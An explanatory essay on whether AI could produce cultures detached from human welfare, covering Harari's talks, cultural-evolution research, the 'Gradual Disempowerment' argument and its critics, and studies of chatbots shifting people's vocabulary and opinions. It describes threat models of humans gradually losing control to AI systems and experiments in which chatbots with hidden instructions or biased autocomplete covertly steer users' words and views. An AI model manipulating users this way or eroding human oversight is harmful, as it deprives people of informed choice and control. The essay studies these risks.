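# Could AI Create Cultures That Do Not Reflect Human Concerns?

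## The claim and the ideas behind it

The claim that AI could create cultures that do not reflect human concerns is a forecast about beliefs and values, separate from the older fear of machines that attack people or take their jobs. Until recently, people wrote nearly every story, law, prayer and joke that other people learned from. Chatbots now write some of them, and software ranks much of what people see online. Some writers expect this to change the values people live by, and expect the new values to depend less and less on people's welfare or on what people would want on reflection.

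The best-known advocate of the claim is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*. In an April talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) described language as the operating system of every human culture. He argued that people created gods, money and human rights by telling stories and writing laws, so a machine that masters language can influence all of them. AI, he said, could "eat the whole of human culture", digest it and pour out new cultural creations, whereas a printing press can only spread books that people have written. He expected AI to imitate its human models for the first few years and then move further from them each year, until people might live inside the dreams of "an alien intelligence", by which he meant a non-human one. He saw no sign that the machines were conscious, and he granted that they also had enormous positive potential.

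Harari's timing and confidence changed within that year. In the talk, he said people might "soon" be living inside those dreams. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, his essay for *The Economist* the same month, which the news site Ynet reprinted, he wrote "in the coming decades". At a London festival in September, he called the replacement of human culture "very likely" within a few years, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*.

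He argued the claim more fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to the session transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, and therefore "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". His examples were law, books and religion. He focused on Judaism, in which people hold authority because they have learned the words in its books, and said that an AI can remember all of those words while no human can. He added that most of the words in people's minds would soon come from a machine.

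Harari moves too quickly from "made of words" to "taken over". A statute binds people because a legislature passed it and courts apply it, so a chatbot doesn't change the law by drafting a better statute. Harari partly allows for this, since his sentences about law, books and religion all begin with an "if", and he says that people also have feelings that no words capture. But in the talks he doesn't explain how a machine's words come to displace a person's words in somebody's life. The study of cultural evolution at least provides the vocabulary for describing such a mechanism.

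### How culture evolves

Culture is what people learn from others and pass on, such as beliefs, practices, values, language and art. Cultural evolution is how culture changes over time, and researchers usually break it into variation, transmission and selection.

People write different kinds of notes to a colleague whose mother has died. One note says that she is in a better place, another says only "I'm so sorry", and another offers to bring dinner on Thursday. These differences are called variation, and each version is a cultural variant, one form of a practice that competes with other forms to be copied. People learn to write such notes from notes they have received, from cards in shops, or from a parent who stood over them while they wrote. This copying is called transmission, and whoever carries a variant and passes it on is its host.

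Some versions then get copied more than others, which is selection. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) describes two common reasons. Conformity bias leads people to prefer a widespread variant to a rare one, so a newcomer will write "thinking of you" if most of the office does. Prestige bias leads people to imitate those of high status, so bringing dinner catches on if the director does it. Copying errors add further variants, as when a daughter half-remembers her father's phrase and writes something slightly different.

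After thirty years the office has a custom that carries a value, perhaps that a decent colleague visits the bereaved or leaves them in peace. No one decided on it. The mourner's comfort shapes it only indirectly, by affecting what people copy. Most of the argument about AI relies on this indirect link.

Some scholars reject the comparison with Darwinian evolution. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) argues that natural selection explains change only where new variants arise at random, and that people do not invent at random. They reason, draw analogies and solve problems, so their thinking sets the direction of change and later selection has little effect on it. The point is fair, but the argument about AI can still hold, because it uses evolution only in the loose sense that variants arise, spread and become more or less common. If anything, the objection makes the question about AI more important,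 because where the inventor's thinking sets the direction of a culture, it matters a great deal whether the inventor is a person.

### Machine culture

A large shift in any one of these processes can remake a culture. In their 2023 paper *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues give the example of Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China was a new variant, the printing press changed transmission, and the revived taste for classical ideals changed what people selected. They argue that intelligent machines now act on all three processes at once, and they call the result machine culture, meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, defined culture as information that people acquire from other members of their species. Brinkmann and colleagues broaden this to "other individuals", which allows the teacher to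 be a machine.

Much of the variation that machines add is recombination, such as the armchair in the shape of an avocado that the image generator DALL·E drew on request. The game of Go is a stronger example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and in the second game it played a move that it had estimated a human player would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. It had learned partly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and reached a superhuman level in three days and 4.9 million games. Professional players' decisions, as scored by a similar program, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved abruptly. Some of the new human moves resembled neither the old style nor AlphaGo's.

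Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and mainly reproduce what people have already written. Harari's argument is about words, so the Go evidence supports it less directly than it might seem. But this contrast is weakening because, as the paper notes, developers also apply reinforcement learning to generative systems.

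LLMs also transmit culture. Someone who asks a chatbot how to write to a bereaved colleague gets wording that an older relative might once have supplied. Brinkmann and colleagues expect gains, since chatbots can make documented knowledge easier to find and help revive dying languages. They also expect losses, since LLMs poorly represent communities that have left little text, and a writer from such a community who lets an LLM polish her prose may lose her community's way of speaking.

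Selection works in several directions. Recommender systems, the software that ranks posts, films and possible friends, shape what people learn and from whom, and companies usually design them to keep users engaged. People also select machines by adopting some products and dropping others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they judge a model's answers so that training can push the model towards the ones they prefer. Human selection does not always benefit people, since it can favour chatbots that repeat users' own opinions or stories that are pleasing but false. People also choose between machines and each other. Readers may find a machine's message of sympathy more empathic than a person's but still think less of it when they learn a machine wrote it, because part of what a condolence note conveys is that somebody took the trouble to write it.

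An experiment can test whether people keep a machine's invention after the machine has gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 participants to choose ten moves through networks of links that won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people tend to avoid losses. The experimenters formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, knowing that some players might be machines but not which.

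Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first generation of learners picked a machine to copy. Human players in 9 of the 15 mixed populations used the strategy in every generation through the last, which came three generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine. In the other 6, the strategy died out. People in the mixed populations scored higher than those in the all-human ones, by an estimated 405 points in the first generation of learners and 229 in the last.

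So a variant that people almost never find for themselves can take hold among them and benefit them. However, the researchers fixed the experiment's goal in advance, every player could see who was scoring well, and nobody had to change their idea of what was worth wanting. The scores mattered too. In a simulation that the researchers ran alongside the experiment, the benefit of having machines vanished when learners copied someone at random instead of a high scorer. Most of life has no such scores, and a machine-made custom about grief or loyalty would not come with one.

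Later accounts leave much of the selection to people. *Technohybridism* (2026), which covers changes in word meaning, treats machine-made language as one more input from which people and institutions select. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a loop in which human preferences shape the models, the models talk with people at scale, and both change. Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, come closer to Harari and call AI agents a "partly alien coordinating substrate" in social life. (An AI agent is a system that takes many steps on its own, uses tools and may keep a memory between tasks.) They also argue that as AI models get better at measuring where a culture stands, they get worse at predicting where it will go, because the same technology now operates inside the culture. If they are right, forecasts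 that give a date, including Harari's, deserve little confidence.

### The argument in steps

Harari's talks do not lay the argument out, but to get from his observations to his conclusion he needs something like this:

1. Culture forms people's values, their connected judgements about what is good, important or forbidden.
2. Culture has served people partly because it needed them to make it, carry it and choose it.
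3. AI can take people's place in making, spreading and selecting culture.
4. Nothing else guarantees that culture will go on fitting human concerns.
5. So the values that culture carries may come apart from human concerns.

Few people will dispute that culture forms values, although biology sets limits. Harari himself describes history as the process through which religions and laws interact with food and sex. Whether a machine's words can form values is still an open question. The relevant research includes studies of how chatbots change their users' vocabulary, opinions and reasoning, as well as studies of AI companions and machine persuasion.

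The least familiar step is the claim that culture served people partly because it depended on them. A mourning custom that everybody hated would tend to die out, and a custom that ruined a community would disappear with it. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this idea to economies and states. The evidence for this step is mostly historical and mixed. Harmful customs have often lasted for centuries, so the qualifier "partly" is important.

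Machines can replace people in culture to different degrees. In Go and in the network experiment, people kept variants that machines had made. The evidence on spreading and selecting comes from how people have spoken and written since chatbots arrived, and from experiments on iterated learning, where each learner learns from the output of the one before. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, doubted that replacement would be complete. She said people still enjoy the Olympics although machines and animals outperform the athletes, and that she would value a book by Harari above one by an AI. Harari asked in reply whether you would follow a financial adviser with a life story or an AI that has none but gives better advice. Both could be right about different parts of culture. People who want a result will take it from a machine, but they may refuse the substitute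 when they want another person's effort or company, as they do in much of moral life.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that nothing else guarantees that culture will fit human concerns. AI that learns from human culture may carry human values along with it, and tests of the values that models express can help show whether it does. Laws may correct the worst results, as may people simply refusing to go along with them. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values drift even without AI, in which case there was never much of a guarantee to lose. A fit can also be likely without being guaranteed. The argument so far shows only that AI may create cultures that do not reflect human concerns. To show that it will, its defenders have to identify a pressure that pushes values away from those concerns, and the obvious candidate is ranking content by engagement.

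### Two outcomes and three meanings

The conclusion covers two different outcomes. In one, people live by values that machines have helped to shape, much as Go professionals began to play differently after AlphaGo. In the other, AI agents have a culture of their own, with words, conventions and perhaps norms that pass from agent to agent whether or not people adopt them. At Davos, Harari mentioned a possible small example of the second outcome, a report he had heard that day that AIs had coined the name "the watchers" for humans. He gave no source, and a nickname alone would not amount to a value system.

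Either outcome could happen without the other, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A population of chatbots can settle on a shared convention without changing what any human cares about. But the agents' culture might still govern people who never adopt it. Harari imagines a financial system that AIs have built and no human understands. People would be like horses that can see they are being traded for shiny coins but cannot understand what money is.

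"Does not reflect human concerns" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that humans did not make the culture, that the culture is not good for humans, or that humans do not value it. Harari's word "alien" supports only the first meaning, and he seems to know this. According to the event report in Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he called AI "alien, not evil". The loss-taking strategy in the network experiment came from a machine, yet it raised people's earnings and won over those who saw its results. Cultures that humans make can also be bad for them. In London, Harari listed history's "terrible experiments", including European imperialism and Nazism, all of which were the work of humans.

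What is good for people can also differ from what they approve of. They may welcome a feed that makes them miserable, or reject a custom that would do them good. What they click on or put up with today may also differ from what they would endorse with full information and time to think, and only that considered approval belongs to human concerns. Suppose the office has slipped into sending condolence notes written by a chatbot, and the notes comfort the people who receive them. The custom is partly machine-made and, as far as anyone can measure, good for the mourners. Whether they value it depends on what they would say if they knew a chatbot had written the notes.

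## Why culture has so far depended on serving people

Culture has always needed human beings to remember it and pass it on, and that need may have protected them. The fullest statement of this idea is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people keep these systems roughly in line with their wishes by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work and thinking that the systems need to keep running. Once AI can do that work and thinking, people lose the influence it gave them, and their votes and purchases may count for less too. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position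 paper, so it offers an argument and no experiment.

### What human hosts did for culture

Kulveit and colleagues note that cultural variants have needed human hosts who lived long enough to pass them on, so whatever happened to the hosts also affected the variants. This can favor variants that help people. For example, bitter kinds of cassava, a root crop, contain enough cyanide to poison people, and communities that grow it learned to soak, grate or ferment it before eating. Families who followed the custom stayed healthy and taught it to their children, whether or not anyone knew why it worked, so the custom spread along with the families who practiced it.

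Very harmful cultural variants tended to vanish with the communities that held them. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper that builds on the same argument, repeats this point. People have also steered culture on purpose, as when parents decide what to teach or campaigners persuade their neighbours to give up old habits. This can be much quicker, because nobody has to die or move away.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, did the most to develop the idea that whole communities compete through their customs. In Boyd and Richerson's account, conformity bias makes the members of a community alike and keeps neighbouring communities different. A community whose customs help it cooperate, feed itself or fight will grow, take over its neighbours' land or attract imitators. One with worse customs may shrink or break up, and its survivors join other groups and adopt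 their habits. A custom can therefore die out while most of the people who held it live on. The process is slow because communities seldom fail.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, gave an extreme example in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. The Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, believed in no violence and no sex, he said, and there are none left. But only an elite among the Cathars gave up sex, and it took a crusade and then the Inquisition to destroy the movement. One group's culture did displace another's, but it did so by force, which is no evidence that its customs were better to live under.

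Chinese foot-binding is an example of how much harm selection between groups can leave in place. For about a thousand years, families bound young girls' feet tightly enough to break the bones, and many of the girls never walked properly again. Mothers who had suffered it did it to their daughters because a girl with unbound feet had trouble finding a husband. The practice crippled individuals but did not ruin their communities, so selection between groups did little to remove it. Foot-binding collapsed within a few decades around 1900, after reformers campaigned against it and families jointly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If this case is typical, selection between groups removes customs that ruin whole communities, but people have to end other harmful customs deliberately.

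80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short guide to the argument, grants that social systems have produced wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. This is decent evidence that large social systems have served people on the whole. It's weaker evidence about why, because science and industry could have produced much of the gain regardless of what happened to customs. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that competition between groups had already become much weaker before AI. Societies are richer now and increasingly share one global culture, so a bad custom is less likely to wipe out the people who hold it.

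### What changes when machines do the copying

In the same interview, Duvenaud said that machines could also begin to carry norms and beliefs, which might then develop mostly among machines. An early sign of machines carrying culture is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that later models could imitate. Duvenaud also said that people will spend so much time talking to machines that much of what they learn will reach them through machines. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said he was already close to spending half his time in the office with AIs.

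A toy model makes the mechanism easier to see. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from data. Imagine a fasting regime that makes its followers ill but looks impressive in photographs. In each generation, meaning each round of copying, the regime gains 5% because it is catchy and loses 8% because followers fall ill and stop recommending it. It therefore declines by 3% a generation. Now suppose that a share *m* of the copying runs through machines, which never fall ill. The loss applies only to the remaining share, 1 − *m*, and the regime grows at this rate:

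growth per generation = 0.05 − 0.08(1 − *m*)

The two effects balance when 1 − *m* equals 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or 0.625, so the regime spreads once *m* exceeds 0.375.

| Share of copying through machines | Change per generation | What happens to the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3% | Halves in about 23 generations |
| 0.375 | 0% | Holds steady |
| 0.5 | +1% | Doubles in about 70 generations |
| 1 | +5% | Doubles in about 14 generations |

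The regime is no healthier than before, but illness among its followers no longer slows the regime's spread enough to stop it.

The same arithmetic gives different thresholds for different harms. If the regime lost 20% a generation through illness, machines would have to do more than 75% of the copying before it could spread. If it lost 6%, they would need to do only about 17%. Mildly harmful customs would therefore start to spread long before anything like a suicide cult. A custom that loses less than 5% spreads without any machines, and foot-binding was presumably one of these. The reverse happens to customs that are dull but good for people. A custom that loses 5% because it is dull and gains 8% because it keeps people healthy will grow while people do the copying, but will start to decline when the machines' share passes the same 37.5%.

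The model treats the rates as fixed and assumes that the regime is equally catchy whether a person or a machine recommends it. It also assumes that machines face no consequences for passing on something harmful, and that nobody notices the problem and campaigns against it. In practice, a company may withdraw a chatbot that makes its customers ill, or the customers may leave first. Withdrawals, departures and campaigns would each raise the threshold or remove it. But a machine can also copy far more often than a person, which would shorten the generations and speed up the spread.

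A printed book can recommend fasting without falling ill from it, so *m* was above zero long before AI. However, a person had to write the book and other people had to recommend it. *Memetic Capture* treats this as the decisive difference, arguing that earlier technologies amplified human participation in culture and that AI could in principle replace it. Guilbeault and colleagues report another view, from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press rather than to minds, because the models summarise and reorganise what people have made. The toy model can still apply to a machine without a mind, as long as the machine keeps recommending the regime after the people who tried it have stopped.

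People might still steer culture deliberately after the change, but fewer of them would be able to. Duvenaud observed in his interview that people used to fight over Wikipedia articles to set the accepted account of a controversy, and that control over how ChatGPT frames the topic now matters in the same way. Parents who dislike what their children are taught in a village can argue with the other villagers, but if a chatbot does the teaching, they have to persuade the company that trains it.

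### Why people might hand culture over

All of this depends on machines taking on a large share of cultural life, which Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary incentives to bring about. AI can supply stories, advice and company cheaply, at any hour, and suited to one person's tastes. It can also meet needs that other people don't, such as when someone has nobody to talk to. Once some producers of culture use AI, the others risk losing their audience.

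Adopting AI may feel like success at first. 80,000 Hours describes leaders and companies that adopt it because it strengthens their position, which pushes their competitors to do the same. A media company can use AI to make more addictive material and gain viewers, and it becomes clear only later that attention was a poor measure of what was good for those viewers. Duvenaud gives the example of existing clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it isn't worthwhile, but a producer who switches to something better gets fewer views.

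People may also give up influence before any machine works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in real life, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. The people in such a team might stop insisting on their own judgement and let the assistant's values shape what they produce. If the team still worked faster, better or more cheaply than people without AI, its output would be chosen over theirs, and more and more culturally important work would express values that people working alone would not have put there. This could happen even if no machine outperformed every human.

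### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, human culture continues and may even thrive, with more art and better tools than people have now, but it becomes a small part of a much larger culture that AI systems make and mostly share among themselves. They compare this with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which live on within a larger society they have little power to direct. The comparison gives a fair idea of what being marginal means, but it is a worse guide to how relative disempowerment would come about. Settlers and governments pushed those cultures aside through war, the seizure of land and compulsory schooling, so their position is an odd model for a culture that thrives.

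In absolute disempowerment, people end up worse off. They may be unable to follow the culture that governs their lives, or they may adopt values that harm them. For example, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that growth-minded institutions might come to regard spending on "legacy" humans as irresponsible when the same resources could run millions of digital beings that seemed more deserving. They could then condemn anyone who objected as prejudiced in favour of their own species. Many humans already find respectable the moral argument that species alone should not decide whose interests count. That argument would only have to spread among hosts who don't suffer its consequences for this to happen, even if no machine hated people.

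Not everyone would object to every future in which humans no longer control society. 80,000 Hours notes that some of these futures look like utopias, with benevolent machines caring for happy people. It worries that humanity could hand over control unintentionally, in a way that few people would endorse. This makes relative disempowerment the harder case to judge, because people in it might be healthier and happier than they are today and still say, on reflection, that they had wanted more say in where things were going.

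### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, agrees that cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, and that losing this constraint would be risky. But he thinks the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its owners or users want, or end with a few people in control of everything. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

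If everyone had an AI adviser that was really on their side, it could warn them that a fashion was making them miserable or that a law would strip them of influence. When 80,000 Hours put this idea to Duvenaud, he called it the biggest reason for hope, but gave reasons it might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as sometimes happens with wars. Governments may also allow citizens only a restricted AI that won't help them organise against the government. He expected AI to strengthen harmful incentives but also to make coordination easier, and he thought it unclear which effect would be larger.

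*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from Kulveit's research group, argues that if everyone gets an AI adviser, corporations and states will get them too, and can pay for better ones. Today a company relies on human thinking, so a person who sues it has some chance of outwitting the people on the other side. A person with a cheap personal AI would have less chance against the most expensive model the company could run. A company can also design its AIs to work together, whereas millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things. The group still favours personal AIs, but argues that people would also need something like a state that works to empower its citizens. It presents much of this as a bet, and says it had to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AIs for lack of money.

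In online comments on the paper, Duvenaud says the disagreement comes down to whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, a question that research might answer. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a way out, or they might find new ways to threaten one another. He says he isn't certain, and concedes that the paper did not directly address the objection that loyal AIs would look after their owners.

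These replies make it plausible that obedient AI would not be enough to protect most people. They are weaker against the other half of Davidson's claim, because the owners and officials of the corporations and states that come out ahead might keep their power. A culture steered by a few thousand owners would still reflect some people's concerns, but it could fail nearly everyone else. That would be enough to support the claim that culture may stop serving human welfare, though some humans would still be in charge.

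Some of the dispute also comes from the word "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on misalignment. A feed that holds people's attention for as long as possible, for example, may be aligned with the company that ordered it. If "aligned" means that the AI serves what humanity would want after careful thought, a culture that goes badly wrong is close to proof of misalignment, and Davidson's point is true almost by definition.

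He also argues that if humans go on owning the capital, or tax what the machines earn, they will do most of the buying even when AI does all the producing. They can then refuse culture that is bad for them. People who let AI exploit them would visibly do worse and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The network experiment described earlier offers some support for this, since people kept the machines' strategy after seeing which players scored well. In the toy model, the fasting regime grows 1% a generation when machines do half the copying. Pushback that shrank the regime by 2% a generation would turn that growth into a 1% decline. If machines did all the copying, the pushback would have to exceed 5% for the regime to shrink.

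*Individual AI representatives* answers that economic solutions of this kind ignore where people's preferences come from. When foot-binding was customary, families were free to choose brides with unbound feet, but most didn't, because the culture that harmed their daughters had also taught them what to want in a daughter-in-law. If machines write most of what people read, they will influence the tastes by which people are supposed to judge them. Consumers would probably still reject a culture that was openly killing them, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive and to keep their children alive. They would be much less likely to reject one that wasted their time or slowly narrowed what they cared about, because people have trouble noticing that kind of harm in others and even more trouble noticing it in themselves.

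Voters could step in where consumers fail, but Duvenaud doubts that they would keep the power to do so. He argues that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and that this need will fade along with human labour. Kulveit and colleagues add that losing influence in one area could lead people to lose it in others, since economic power shapes both politics and cultural narratives. Davidson replies that these links could just as well work in people's favour, because the economy, the state and culture all start out in fairly good order and each might help to keep the others that way. Neither side has measured how strong the links are.

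Jedlička (2026) makes a similar complaint from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Both leave out the people who would organise against the change, as well as reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to push back when something threatens one's freedom. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Davidson likewise thinks that a slow process would give people time to see what was happening and respond, although *Memetic Capture* includes the failure to recognise the loss in its definition of the problem.

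The history of foot-binding supports Jedlička, since organised refusal ended in a few decades a custom that had survived selection for centuries. But the reformers appealed to the people who passed the custom on, who had watched their own daughters suffer. A campaign against a custom that machines pass on would also have to persuade the companies that run the machines, which may be making money from it.

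## How AI changes human language and thinking

A machine can pass on a custom only if people adopt what it produces and keep using it without the machine. This is easiest to detect in vocabulary, because researchers can count words and ChatGPT used some words noticeably often. After OpenAI released it in November 2022, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became much more common in scientific papers. *Technohybridism* cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been processed with an LLM.

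However, a paper may contain "delve" only because its author pasted in a chatbot's sentence, without adopting the word themselves. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked at speech too. In more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences, words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and talks. But conference speakers often work from notes, which a chatbot may have drafted, so unscripted conversation is a better test.

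### Words that people pick up

The largest study of unscripted speech is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), who later extended it with recordings up to April 2026. They first asked GPT models to polish texts that people had written, such as abstracts, emails and school essays, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared after the polishing. They then transcribed podcasts and kept the episodes that had at least two speakers and sounded spontaneous, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

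They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For each word, they built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use tracked that word's use before the release. Any gap that opened after the release is the estimated effect. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its comparison, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 32% in education podcasts, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. The rise was only 9% in a sample from all categories, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose and 8 fell, but only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically credible.

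The same team then ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of sums and puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. The team randomly assigned which synonym each person saw, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

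People do this with each other to about the same degree, as Yakura and colleagues point out. But a colleague who says "mug" may influence an office, while a popular chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people. The experiment covered a single session with native English speakers who already knew the word "mug", so it can't show how long people would keep using a less familiar word.

The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of recordings, it was 15% below its comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories. By then "delve" was notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had also released models that used it less. The new models could explain a return to the old level, but they explain a fall below it less well, because other words that ChatGPT avoids had not become rarer in speech. People were probably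 avoiding a word that made them sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which never became as notorious, remained more common than before.

This gives some support to Davidson's and Jedlička's view that people will push back. But speakers could drop "delve" only because they had learned to recognise it, and almost nobody in the picture game recognised what the chatbot was doing.

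A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found more mixed results in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. The use of twenty words that LLMs overuse rose by about 23% overall, while the use of 87 of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. Only five of the twenty rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell. "Delve" rose from about three uses per million words to about four, a large percentage increase that still left the word rare and could be chance in a sample of that size.

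Most of this work covers English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave a GPT model the first half of each of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with that meaning were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then counted the 20 most overused words in each language in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, with increases in 26 languages and decreases in 8, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Journalists may have used chatbots to draft some of this news, but the results still suggest that the same AI habits are influencing languages as different as Romanian and Japanese.

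### AI or ordinary fashion?

Words come into fashion without machines, as "dude" and "touch base" did. Many of the words ChatGPT favours were already becoming more common before 2022, so it may have sped up a trend it learned from people. Anderson and colleagues therefore leave the question of cause open. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a raw shift in vocabulary combines changes in how people write with changes in who is writing. If a conference attracts authors from new countries or disciplines, its average vocabulary will change even if no individual writes differently.

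Comparing a word with its synonyms deals with part of this problem. If podcast hosts had simply become more formal, "investigate" should have risen along with "delve". Yakura and colleagues checked the timing by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. The words typical of ChatGPT showed no similar upturn at any of those dates. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) found that 9,353 (13%) of the 71,993 words that scientific papers used both before and after ChatGPT changed significantly in frequency. The researchers also had an LLM paraphrase original papers and looked for words that had changed in the same way. Almost all the words they found were general ones. Technical terms presumably rose and fell for other reasons, such as a change in what scientists were studying.

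*Technohybridism* defines machine-attributable change as the difference between the language people use and the language they would have used if nobody had taken up any machine wording. For such a change to occur, people must adopt the machine's wording, it must remain in use, and it must differ from what they would have said anyway. A claim of machine influence would be weaker if the change were just as large in fields where hardly anyone uses AI, if it had begun before people adopted AI, or if the new wording disappeared as soon as people stopped using the tool.

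The podcast study meets these standards fairly well. The rise began at the right time and was largest in science and technology, where people had probably seen the most machine-written text. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because use of the study's most famous word has already started to fall.

As *Technohybridism* acknowledges, the definition also misses cases where chatbots write the same letters and reports that people would have written. A comparison will find no change, even though more and more of the language comes through machines. This would worry Kulveit and colleagues, since culture could depend less and less on people for years before a word count showed anything unusual.

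Frequent use alone doesn't make a word a norm. *Technohybridism* describes a hypothetical case in which teachers adopt a chatbot's phrases for giving feedback and later write them into the criteria for marking essays. Students who write differently then lose marks, and they may never know that the standard came from a machine. The paper says there is no systematic evidence yet that this has happened.

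### Opinions written with an assistant

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions as well as their word choice. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about social media with an assistant set to favour one side. Both the participants' arguments and the views they reported afterwards moved towards that side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the bias, and the result was the same for a second topic.

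*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants who wrote with a biased autocomplete moved about half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Ready-made arguments had less effect than the suggestions, and warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

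Half a point is a lot for one short writing task. However, the survey came right after the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The researchers had also introduced the bias deliberately.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI suggestions affect what people write. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then stopped searching their memories and started deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. Topics raised by suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always change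 the text.

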